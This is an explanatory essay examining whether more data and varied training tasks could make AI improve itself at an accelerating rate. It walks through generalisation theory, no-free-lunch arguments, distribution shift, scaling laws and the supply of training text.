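# Whether more training data and tasks can make AI improve itself at an accelerating rate

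## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to improve the process that produces better AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. It is usually called an intelligence explosion when each round also comes faster than the last for a sustained period. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far outdid every human at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good left implicit that the process has to repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Ord (2026) makes this step explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

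Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they get most of their abilities from training. Some researchers expect that training on ever more data and varied tasks will give AI more general abilities, that these will make it better at AI research, and that the better research will produce a stronger AI sooner. Others expect the cycle to stall, because trained models can rely on the particulars of their training and perform poorly on anything else. Leading companies already use their own models to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether progress was more likely to speed up or level off.

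The claim is easier to examine as a chain of four links:

1. Training on more data and more varied tasks lowers a model's error.
2. The lower error comes with abstraction, meaning learned rules that hold beyond the examples that taught them, and not only with memory.
3. The abstraction extends to AI research, including research unlike past research.
4. The resulting gains are large enough to speed up the next round.

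Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. For example, a sceptic may accept that models learn real abstractions, and even that they will become good researchers, but still deny that each generation will take less time to arrive than the one before.

### How training works

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Developers do this in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in detail. The first big stage for a language model is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text in passages from across the internet, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the predictions are wrong. The training set contains billions or trillions of examples, and pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or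 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Each task sits inside an environment, which consists of the actions the model can take, how the setting responds, and the grader. In a programming environment, the model might edit files and run the code, and automatic checks would determine the score. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads the AI company SSI, described the basic version of RL in a 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In that version, the model may take thousands of steps before it submits a solution, and a single grade for the solution is then used as the training signal for every step.

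Pretraining is roughly like a student reading everything in the library before an exam, and RL is like taking practice exams and getting the marks back. Sutskever doubts that pretraining has a human counterpart, because a teenager has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, yet understands what they know more deeply.

### Memory, rules and unfamiliar questions

The student analogy is more useful for showing what can go wrong. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares two students who prepare from past exam papers. One memorises every answer. The other has a worse memory but picks up patterns. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser scores 100% and the other student about 90%. If every question is new, the second student still scores about 90%, but the memoriser may be unable to answer any.

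The training error is the average error on the past papers, which is zero for the memoriser and 10% for the other student. In symbols, for a model f and n training pairs of question x and answer y, it is (1/n) Σ l(f(x), y), where l measures how wrong each answer is. The generalisation error, which is what matters for most purposes, is the expected value of l on fresh pairs from the same source. Nobody can calculate it exactly, since that would take an endless supply of fresh questions. Developers therefore estimate it with the test error, which is the average error on examples held back from training.

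Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. Overfitting means doing well on the training cases without a matching gain on new ones. A model can also overfit a test. If developers keep choosing whichever model does best on one test set, the score gradually stops being evidence of how well the model does on anything else. Sutskever suspects something similar happens in RL, where companies may pick training tasks with the public tests in mind and so end up with models that are less useful than their scores suggest.

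A model can benefit from both memorising examples and learning rules, just as a student does better by learning how to form the past tense and also memorising the irregular verbs. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the research, uses penguins as an example. A model that changed its general rule about birds to fit penguins might do worse on all other birds, so it may be better off storing the penguin as an exception. The chain therefore depends on whether a model has learned rules in addition to memorising examples.

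We can't answer that from test error alone. A student who has memorised a hundred years of past exam papers may score very well on the next one by finding the nearest old question and adapting its answer, since hardly any question will be wholly new. More data has then lowered the error on questions the student has never seen, with little abstraction. To tell this student from one who understands the subject, an examiner has to set questions unlike any in the past papers, or look at the working. Researchers can similarly test a model on tasks of a different kind or inspect the network.

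Questions from the same source as the training data are *in distribution*, and questions of a different kind are *out of distribution*. A distribution shift is a change from the first to the second, as when a student who trained on multiple-choice chemistry questions has to write a physics essay in the exam. The usual reasoning from test scores assumes that training and test cases come from the same source. D2L states that without this assumption, we can't conclude anything about performance on the new cases unless we assume something else about how the two sources are related. Much of the disagreement over self-improvement is about distribution shift, because a research method that nobody has invented yet isn't in any training set, so an AI doing original research must cope with at least some shift.

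### Quantity, quality and coverage

"More data" can mean several things, and the claim is stronger for some than for others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, offers a useful split:

- *Quantity* is more data of a kind that developers already hold. Its examples are more Wikipedia text and more programming environments at the same level of difficulty. For the student, it is another stack of papers from the same exam.
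- *Quality* is better demonstrations of skills that the data already covers, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. The student gets the same papers with a good examiner's worked answers. Removing bad examples counts as well.
- *Coverage* is data on skills that the data does not yet contain. Existing data might include many finished financial models in Excel, for instance, and no record of how anyone built one. The student gets papers from a subject that was missing from the shelf.

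Adding varied tasks mostly serves to cover more kinds of problems. Abstraction ought to reduce the new data this takes, because a learner that works out general rules can fill many gaps for itself, whereas one that works mostly from memory needs new data for every gap.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best; the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models are like the first, only more so. Patel drew out two possible responses. Developers can keep adding training environments until they have covered everything that matters, or they can look for a way of training that gets more out of each one. The second approach aims for transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another, and for sample efficiency, which is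 how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. The case for scaling up training depends on at least one of these approaches working for AI research.

### Steady, assisted and accelerating improvement

Fast, steady progress in AI needs no help from AI itself, though people often treat any fast progress as a sign of the loop that Good described. Companies buy more chips, the chips get better, and human researchers find more efficient methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies the yearly growth from these sources (about 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 from spending and 3 from algorithms) and gets roughly a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better methods. That growth is extremely fast but steady, because each tenfold rise takes the same amount of time.

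AI-assisted improvement begins when AI does part of the work. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the company's engineers first copying short snippets of code out of chatbots and later handing whole files to coding agents. Help of a fixed size raises the pace only once. If a tool doubles what researchers get done and then stays as it is, progress continues at twice the old speed without accelerating further.

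For AI's self-improvement to accelerate, its help with research must keep growing and must outpace the rising difficulty of research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this condition as a ratio, R = χa/σ. In this ratio, a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and other bottlenecks to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder as the field advances. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 3 and σ is 2. R is then 0.75 if half the benefit survives and 1.2 if 80% survives.

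In Burtsev's simplest model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone is poor evidence of a loop. R can also drop back below 1 as a line of research runs out of new gains, so a burst of acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion only if it lasts.

In the exam analogy, a student can improve by studying longer or by borrowing good notes. Improvement would accelerate if the student became a tutor and trained a better tutor, who then trained an even better one, with each taking less time to train than the last.

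Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary in breadth. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Ord includes cases in which humans still do nearly all the work and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Ord's broader definition fits the four links better, because gains could compound while people still do some of the research.

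### What a broken link would mean

If more data stopped lowering error, AI would still have other sources of progress, such as better algorithms and larger computers. Progress would probably slow, and it would stop only if those sources also stopped producing gains.

If models lowered their error only by memorizing their training data, their abilities would be strong only where that data is dense, and someone would have to collect or construct data for each new skill. Such models could still take over much routine research work.

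If abstraction exists but does not reach all of AI research, the parts it misses may limit how fast research can go. Toner and colleagues describe one possibility using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go five times as fast, and improving the automated part further could not speed it up. In another of their scenarios, the "expanding pie", researchers keep discovering that progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very rapid, but humans would remain central to it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a reason to expect some such limit. Recent training has concentrated on problems whose answers a computer can check, and success there does not imply success at the rest of research,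 such as choosing a research question, where there is no answer to check against.

This link may be avoidable, though. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can learn either game. An AI with fairly narrow abilities might therefore discover a learning method with much wider use, just as a student who knows only chemistry might find a way of studying that also works for physics. The AI would still have to be good enough at AI research to discover the method.

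Finally, AI might do all the research and still produce too little to speed up the next round. Toner and colleagues call this a "fizzle", in which automation keeps rising while capabilities level off fairly early. In a milder failure, progress would continue without accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) observes that this could happen even with large gains, because the next generation may take just as long to build and more resources to check. A shortage can also delay the loop without breaking it, as Forethought argues about missing data.

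### Which evidence tests which link

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the overall dispute in advance. Someone who expects a plateau can regard whatever AI has automated so far as the easy part, and someone who expects an explosion can regard each obstacle as a temporary fault in the tools. Evidence about a single link in the claim is harder to reinterpret this way. Scaling curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, test whether more data lowers error. Learning theory and experiments on small models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect, give evidence on whether abstraction accompanies lower error. Experiments that train language models on more tasks, and the record of today's leading models, test how broadly the abstraction applies, though only part of this evidence concerns AI research. Experiments in which models produce their own training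 data are a small version of the self-improvement loop, and measurements inside AI companies test whether AI helps enough to speed up the next round. Forecasts combine all four links and rely on argued assumptions where measurements are missing.

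## What learning theory says about overfitting and generalisation

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how far performance on training data predicts performance on new cases. It offers two arguments against today's AI systems, but neither is strong. Its older results suggested that large neural networks would generalise poorly, and one of its theorems is the best-known argument that no learner can be general. However, the theory gives no assurance that these systems can handle the kind of novelty that research involves.

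### The simplest bound

Suppose that training picks one model from a list fixed before seeing any data. Each model's training error is an average over a random sample, like the result of an opinion poll, so it is usually close to the model's true error. For a single model, the chance that the training error on n independent examples is more than ε below the true error is at most e^(−2nε²).

Picking the best performer from a long list is riskier, because a longer list gives luck more chances to produce an impressive score. With |H| models, the chance that at least one of them looks too good by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

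generalisation error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here H is the list of models, |H| is the number of models in it, n is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the chance we accept of a misleading sample. Both errors are fractions between 0 and 1.

There are 2^1,000,000 models that can be written in one million bits, so ln|H| is about 693,000. Setting δ to 0.05 adds only 3 to that. With 10 million training examples, the gap is at most √(693,150 / 20,000,000), or about 0.19. With a hundred times as many examples, one billion, the bound is ten times smaller, about 0.019. A model that got 5% of its training questions wrong would then get no more than about 7% of new ones wrong.

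The bound applies only when the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases. Near-copies of old examples and text that the model wrote for itself don't count as fresh draws. A small value proves that a model generalises, but a model may also generalise when the value is large.

### Why large networks were expected to overfit

A network with more weights can become more kinds of model, so its list of possible models is longer. An image network with 1.65 million weights, at 32 bits per weight, takes about 53 million bits to write down. If it is trained on 50,000 pictures, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 19. Theorists call this bound vacuous, meaning useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

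Classical theory refines this by replacing the length of the list with its capacity, a measure of how flexibly the models on it can fit any data at all. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a guarantee for every possible source of data exists only if the capacity is finite, and that it weakens as the capacity grows. The practical advice was to keep models small or penalise complicated ones, and to expect test error to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as models became flexible enough to capture the real patterns, then rising as they began to fit noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a standard textbook's warning that a perfect score on the training data is a sign of overfitting and usually means poor results on new cases.

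Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this fitted the facts badly. They trained the 1.65-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. It classified every training picture correctly, and 85.75% of new ones. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained the same network in the same way. It again matched every training label, but scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 categories.

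The same network can memorise nonsense labels perfectly and yet learn to classify new pictures when trained on the real labels, so nothing about the network alone explains the difference. Training cannot be limited to a small, simple part of what a network can represent because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner confined to simple models would have failed to fit the nonsense labels, which these networks fitted. The usual safeguards against overfitting do not explain the result either, because switching them off lowered accuracy on new pictures only from about 89% to 86%.

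In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) increased a model's capacity beyond the point where it could just fit every training example. Test error first fell, then rose towards that point as textbooks predicted, but unexpectedly fell again beyond it, a pattern called double descent. A rough explanation is that at the threshold hardly any setting of the weights fits all the data, so training ends up with one that does, even if the resulting function is contorted. Far beyond the threshold, many settings fit perfectly, and smoother ones become easy to find.

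Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) studied the effect in modern deep networks. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that it was strongest when some of the labels were wrong, and weaker when training stopped early. Nakkiran and colleagues also found medium-sized models that did worse with more data after a fixed number of passes through it. This is a real but narrow exception to the first link in the chain. Extra data raises the size a model needs to fit all its training data, so a model that was above that size can end up right at it. A much larger model doesn't have this problem.

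### Counting the bits in the trained model

Wilson argues that mathematics older than the deep learning boom already covers all of this, and traces double descent back to a paper of 1989. The main step is to stop treating every model on the list alike. Before training, give each model h a share P(h) of a total of 1. The bound on the gap then becomes

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If every model gets an equal share of 1/|H|, the result is the simple bound. If models with short descriptions get larger shares, the penalty depends on the trained model's compressed size in bits, rather than on how many other models the network could have become. To get a guarantee, one trains a network, compresses the file, counts the bits and puts the number into the formula. Wilson reports such a guarantee for a network with millions of weights. With 95% probability, it would misclassify at most 16.6% of new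 CIFAR-10 pictures.

The formula also gives different bounds for random and real labels, as it should. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and any model that reproduces them all almost certainly needs a description at least that long. That length alone puts the bound at 1.07, which guarantees nothing. Networks trained on real labels can be compressed much further because real labels have patterns.

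Wilson calls the tendency behind this a soft bias, meaning that the model can fit anything but tends towards simple fits where they exist. His example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but uses the high powers to fit pure noise. Large networks seem to have a similar bias, and a stronger one than small networks, though Wilson calls the reason an open question. One clue comes from researchers who drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data. That network generalised about as well as a normally trained one, which suggests that, among the weight settings that fit the data, the ones that generalise are far more common.

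Sterkenburg and colleagues think such accounts rely too much on the idea of simplicity. How simple a model looks depends on the language used to describe it. The curves y = sin(αx), for instance, have only one adjustable number but infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation.

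This criticism of the label is fair, but it does less damage to the guarantee. The formula works because any code has only a few short descriptions, so few models with short descriptions could fit the training data by luck. It would hold equally for a code that assigned its shortest descriptions to bizarre models, though trained networks wouldn't compress well in that code. Researchers have measured that trained networks compress well in ordinary codes chosen beforehand, and the guarantee follows from that measurement. There is still no proof of why training on real data so reliably produces networks that compress.

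Compression is useful but incomplete evidence for the second link. A student who can answer ten thousand old multiple-choice questions from one page of notes must have found patterns. But the pattern could be that the longest option is usually right, which works only on exams by the same author.

### Why bigger language models overfit less

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to pretraining. A compute-optimal model has the balance of size and training data that gives the lowest error for a given amount of computing, in practice about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, for each weight. Because this ratio stays fixed as models grow, a bound based on the number of weights per token would not improve.

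Finzi and colleagues found other quantities that do shrink as models grow. Larger models' losses vary less from one token to the next, which makes the average over the training data more reliable. Larger models also lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a few bits each, so they are easier to compress. The team checked this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but had to drop the largest because rounding damaged it too much. In a typical case, the bound on the gap was about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The training loss was about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss was below 4. That guarantee is loose but still far better than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 11.

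They also estimated how much information each model had absorbed by adding up the gap between its loss throughout training and its final loss. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of model size. Since the training data grows in proportion to model size, the information stored per token falls, and a bound based on the estimate tightens steadily with scale. At the sizes of the Pythia models, this bound is still looser than the other one.

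The guarantee covers next-token prediction in contexts like those in the training text, not whole answers. The argument that the gap between training and test loss keeps shrinking also assumes that loss will continue to follow its usual power law, and Finzi and colleagues do not explain why it does. Still, the old worry that a bigger model will merely memorise more has little support in compute-optimal pretraining, where the measured gap is small compared with the rest of the error.

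Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained the first useful generalisation bounds for RL in a model with billions of weights, even though RL on a narrower set of tasks might seem more likely to produce overfitting. They trained a four-billion-weight model with ordinary RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. They then taught its skills to a second copy of the original model, allowing only a tiny, heavily rounded change to the weights. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy, and the change to its weights was on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the change to the first one's.

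They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks in each. The guaranteed accuracy on new tasks was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the compressed model's score. A change this small can store few of the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so most of the improvement can't come from memorised answers. However, the guarantee applies only to the compressed copy. Standard RL updates were too large to give a useful bound, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that such compression works on models as large as the leading ones.

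### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert published what is usually called the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for yes-or-no problems. Averaged over all possible problems, with each equally likely, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. The theorem is limited to unseen examples because a learner can always score well on examples it has already seen by repeating their answers.

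A small case shows why it is true. Suppose there are eight possible yes-or-no questions and the learner has seen the answers to five. There are eight ways to fill in the other three answers. If all eight are equally likely, any guess about one of those three questions is right in four of them and wrong in the other four. The five known answers therefore don't help, and a learner that extends patterns does no better than one that predicts every pattern will reverse.

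A related theorem, which involves no averaging, shows that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

The no-free-lunch theorem would show that no amount of training can produce general intelligence, as people sometimes infer, only if the problems an intelligent system will face were spread evenly over all the logically possible ones. Almost all logically possible problems are noise, in which the known answers carry no information about the rest. A system could fail at all of the noise problems and still learn physics, law and programming. The theorem also applies to human brains, so if it ruled out enough generality to do research, it would rule out human researchers.

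The dispute reached a wide audience in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, The Decoder reported. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, which does follow from the theorem. But the self-improvement argument requires a system that is good at AI research, and a system specialised in the structured problems of the real world could be good at that.

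Goldblum and colleagues try to measure how much real problems differ from the theorem's. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The probability that a random string can be compressed by even 21 bits is at most about one in a million, while real datasets can be compressed far more than that. Neural networks also tend towards compressible answers, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks built for photographs. The networks still generalised, with guarantees of the kind described above. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to number sequences with simple rules, that this tendency is stronger in bigger versions, and that even untrained language models show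 it to some degree.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about search, which means finding the best of many options. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only when shuffling a problem's scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Maps of real hills don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights on one produces a map that no longer resembles a landscape. Very few sets of problems meet it, and practical ones are unlikely to.

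These replies refute the claim of impossibility, but they concern one learning algorithm that can learn many different problems when it has examples of each. They don't show that a network already trained on some problems will succeed at others without new examples, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate question. An AI that must work out a research method nobody has demonstrated would have to succeed without such examples.

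### When the new cases come from a different source

The guarantees for language models and RL hold only for new questions from the same source as the training data. They don't limit the error after a distribution shift, when that source changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes several kinds of shift. Under "covariate shift" the questions change but the right answer to each stays the same, while under "concept shift" the right answers change too. AI research can involve both, because researchers face unfamiliar questions when they try a new kind of network, and a training method that helps small models may harm large ones.

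Zhu and colleagues bound the error anyway by supplying the missing information, using labelled examples from the new source. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the bound has to cover only one model, and the complexity penalty disappears. A thousand labelled examples would then give a margin of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. Because this method tests the model on the new source, it doesn't help predict the result beforehand.

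*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) replaces the marked examples with an assumption. The usual corrections for differences between two bodies of text deal only with the observable differences. The paper's method starts from an assumed strength for the hidden differences and calculates a limit on the worst-case error, so the limit is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

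The result closest to research concerns long tasks made of familiar steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has seen examples of each step but never the whole task, and that writes out its work as it goes. They prove that

error on the whole task ≤ (B·k / ln 2) × (sum of the errors on the T steps)

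where T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes at each one, and B is the largest loss that one token can incur. The idea behind the proof is that the final answer can go wrong only if some step does. If each step fails 1% of the time, a nine-step task fails at most 9% of the time. At a hundred steps the same reasoning guarantees nothing.

Their experiments used a four-billion-weight model and five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or rotating them. After training on three-step tasks with each step written out, the model got 99% of new three-step tasks right and 79% of nine-step ones. A model trained to give only the final answer got 76% and 5%. In the training of other models, one of the operations appeared only on its own, never as part of a longer task. These models still got between 67% and 87% of nine-step tasks right, depending on the operation.

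The proof assumes that the training data covers every step in the form the task requires, and that the written work contains everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues left out part of that information, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85% to 68%. The theory covers only training on examples of correct steps, not RL. If the steps change, the bound gains an extra term for each one, equal to the largest difference any model in the class could have between its error on the old version of the step and its error on the new one.

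This result could cover research that recombines known techniques, though the guarantee weakens as the project gets longer. Research that needs a new technique brings in the extra terms, which nobody can calculate before seeing what the technique involves. A model might still find the technique if it had learned a more general rule from training on enough different tasks. The theory doesn't guarantee this or rule it out, so it has to be tested by experiment.

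## How performance changes as training data grows

Learning theory can put an upper limit on a model's error, but the limit is usually far above the error developers measure. To predict the actual error, developers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. These curves are the best evidence for the first step in the argument, that more data lowers error. They also show steeply diminishing returns. Halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes nearly seven times as much data, and the world's public text is probably enough for about two more halvings.

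### How researchers measure a scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and the training sets ranged from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For each model they recorded the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. They then fitted this formula to the results:

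L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which the researchers adjust until the formula matches the measured losses. Each term stands for a different source of error:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can be certain which word comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model.
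- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. It assumes that the model sees every token only once.

Researchers use the formula to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' curves implied that the same computing power would produce a better model if the model were a quarter of the size and trained on over four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

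Longer extrapolations are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same formula only to runs that used little compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The predictions became less accurate as the difference in compute grew.

### Diminishing returns

Hoffmann and colleagues published values of 410.7 for B and 0.28 for β. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding β made matters worse. The corrected values are about 2,085 for B and 0.366 for β. The data term, B/D^β, then comes out at roughly half its original size or less:

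| Training tokens | Data term, original fit | Data term, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 0.037 |
| 100 trillion | 0.05 | 0.016 |

In the corrected fit, increasing the training data from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.048, and increasing it from 10 trillion to 100 trillion lowers it by only 0.021. Each halving of the data term, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data, takes about 6.7 times as much data. If training sets grow 2.7 times a year, as they have recently, the data term shrinks by about 30% a year. For data alone to speed up this decline, training sets would have to grow by a larger multiple each year than the year before.

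The correction did not change the main practical advice. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas their published constants implied about 70. But the floor, E, is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, which is nearly as large as the data term at ten trillion tokens. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how close today's models are to the best possible loss.

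### Small falls in loss and large gains in ability

The formula predicts that loss will fall by only 0.021 between 10 and 100 trillion training tokens. A fall that small can still reflect a large improvement in one skill, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in every hundred is the result of a calculation, and that extra training raises the model's chance of getting these tokens right from 10% to 80%. The loss on each of them falls by ln 8, or 2.08, so the average over all tokens falls by 0.021.

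The same 0.021 could also come from slightly better guesses everywhere, without any new ability. Only tests of ability can distinguish these cases, and most of them suggest that lower loss brings better performance. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

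The link between loss and task performance is weaker when the differences between models are small. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models in each of three settings, by loss and by results on 19 language tasks. The model with the lowest loss always did best on the tasks, but in two of the settings the model with the second-lowest loss did worst.

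Loss is least useful for predicting when an ability will first appear. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that once models show the first signs of an ability, further scaling usually improves it predictably. While models still score no better than chance, it is hard to predict how much more computing power they need before they start to improve. The newsletter AI Snake Oil went further in 2024, arguing that scaling laws describe only next-word prediction, that new abilities follow no known law, and that the past appearance of new abilities is therefore weak evidence that more will appear. The first two points are fair criticisms of forecasting abilities from scaling laws alone. The third is less convincing, because a long record of new abilities is some evidence even without a law to explain it.

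### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that public human text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens. They started from Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages, assuming about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They then lowered this estimate because developers can use only 10–40% of web text without a significant loss of quality, and raised it because repeating the good text can increase its effective size up to five times.

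The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, which fits Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate that the text will run out in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's later forecast is similar. It estimates a stock of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, which developers could use up before 2030.

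By the corrected formula, going from 10 to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by another 0.026, which is the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Using the remaining text would therefore reduce the loss by about that much again, in addition to any gain from larger models. The same reduction could improve ability more or less than it did between Gopher and Chinchilla.

AI Snake Oil argues that more data is always available at a higher price, so "running out" is the wrong way to think about it. Consistent with this, *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that AI companies are buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build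 national AI datasets by 2028.

### Training on the same text again

The cheapest answer to a shortage is to use the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that the value of further passes then fell quickly. They described this by replacing D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

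effective data = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes over them after the first, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast repetition loses its value. If R\* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh data and sixteen are worth about 10.5. The value never exceeds 16 passes' worth, however many passes are made.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice it can do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which it did. Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm by training hundreds of models with up to a billion weights, for up to 16 passes. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

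P × R × N/U

where P is a constant. The penalty rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. Each extra pass lowers the data term by less than the one before, while the penalty keeps rising, so at some point another pass makes the model worse on new text. More flexible versions of the formula fitted better still, and in the most flexible one each repeat did more damage than the last.

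With a fixed amount of computing and 500 million different tokens, the best choice under the ordinary Chinchilla formula was ten passes over the data with a model of 700 million weights, which reached a loss of 3.02. Under Lovelace and colleagues' formula, the best choice was three passes with a model three times as large, which reached a lower loss of 2.88.

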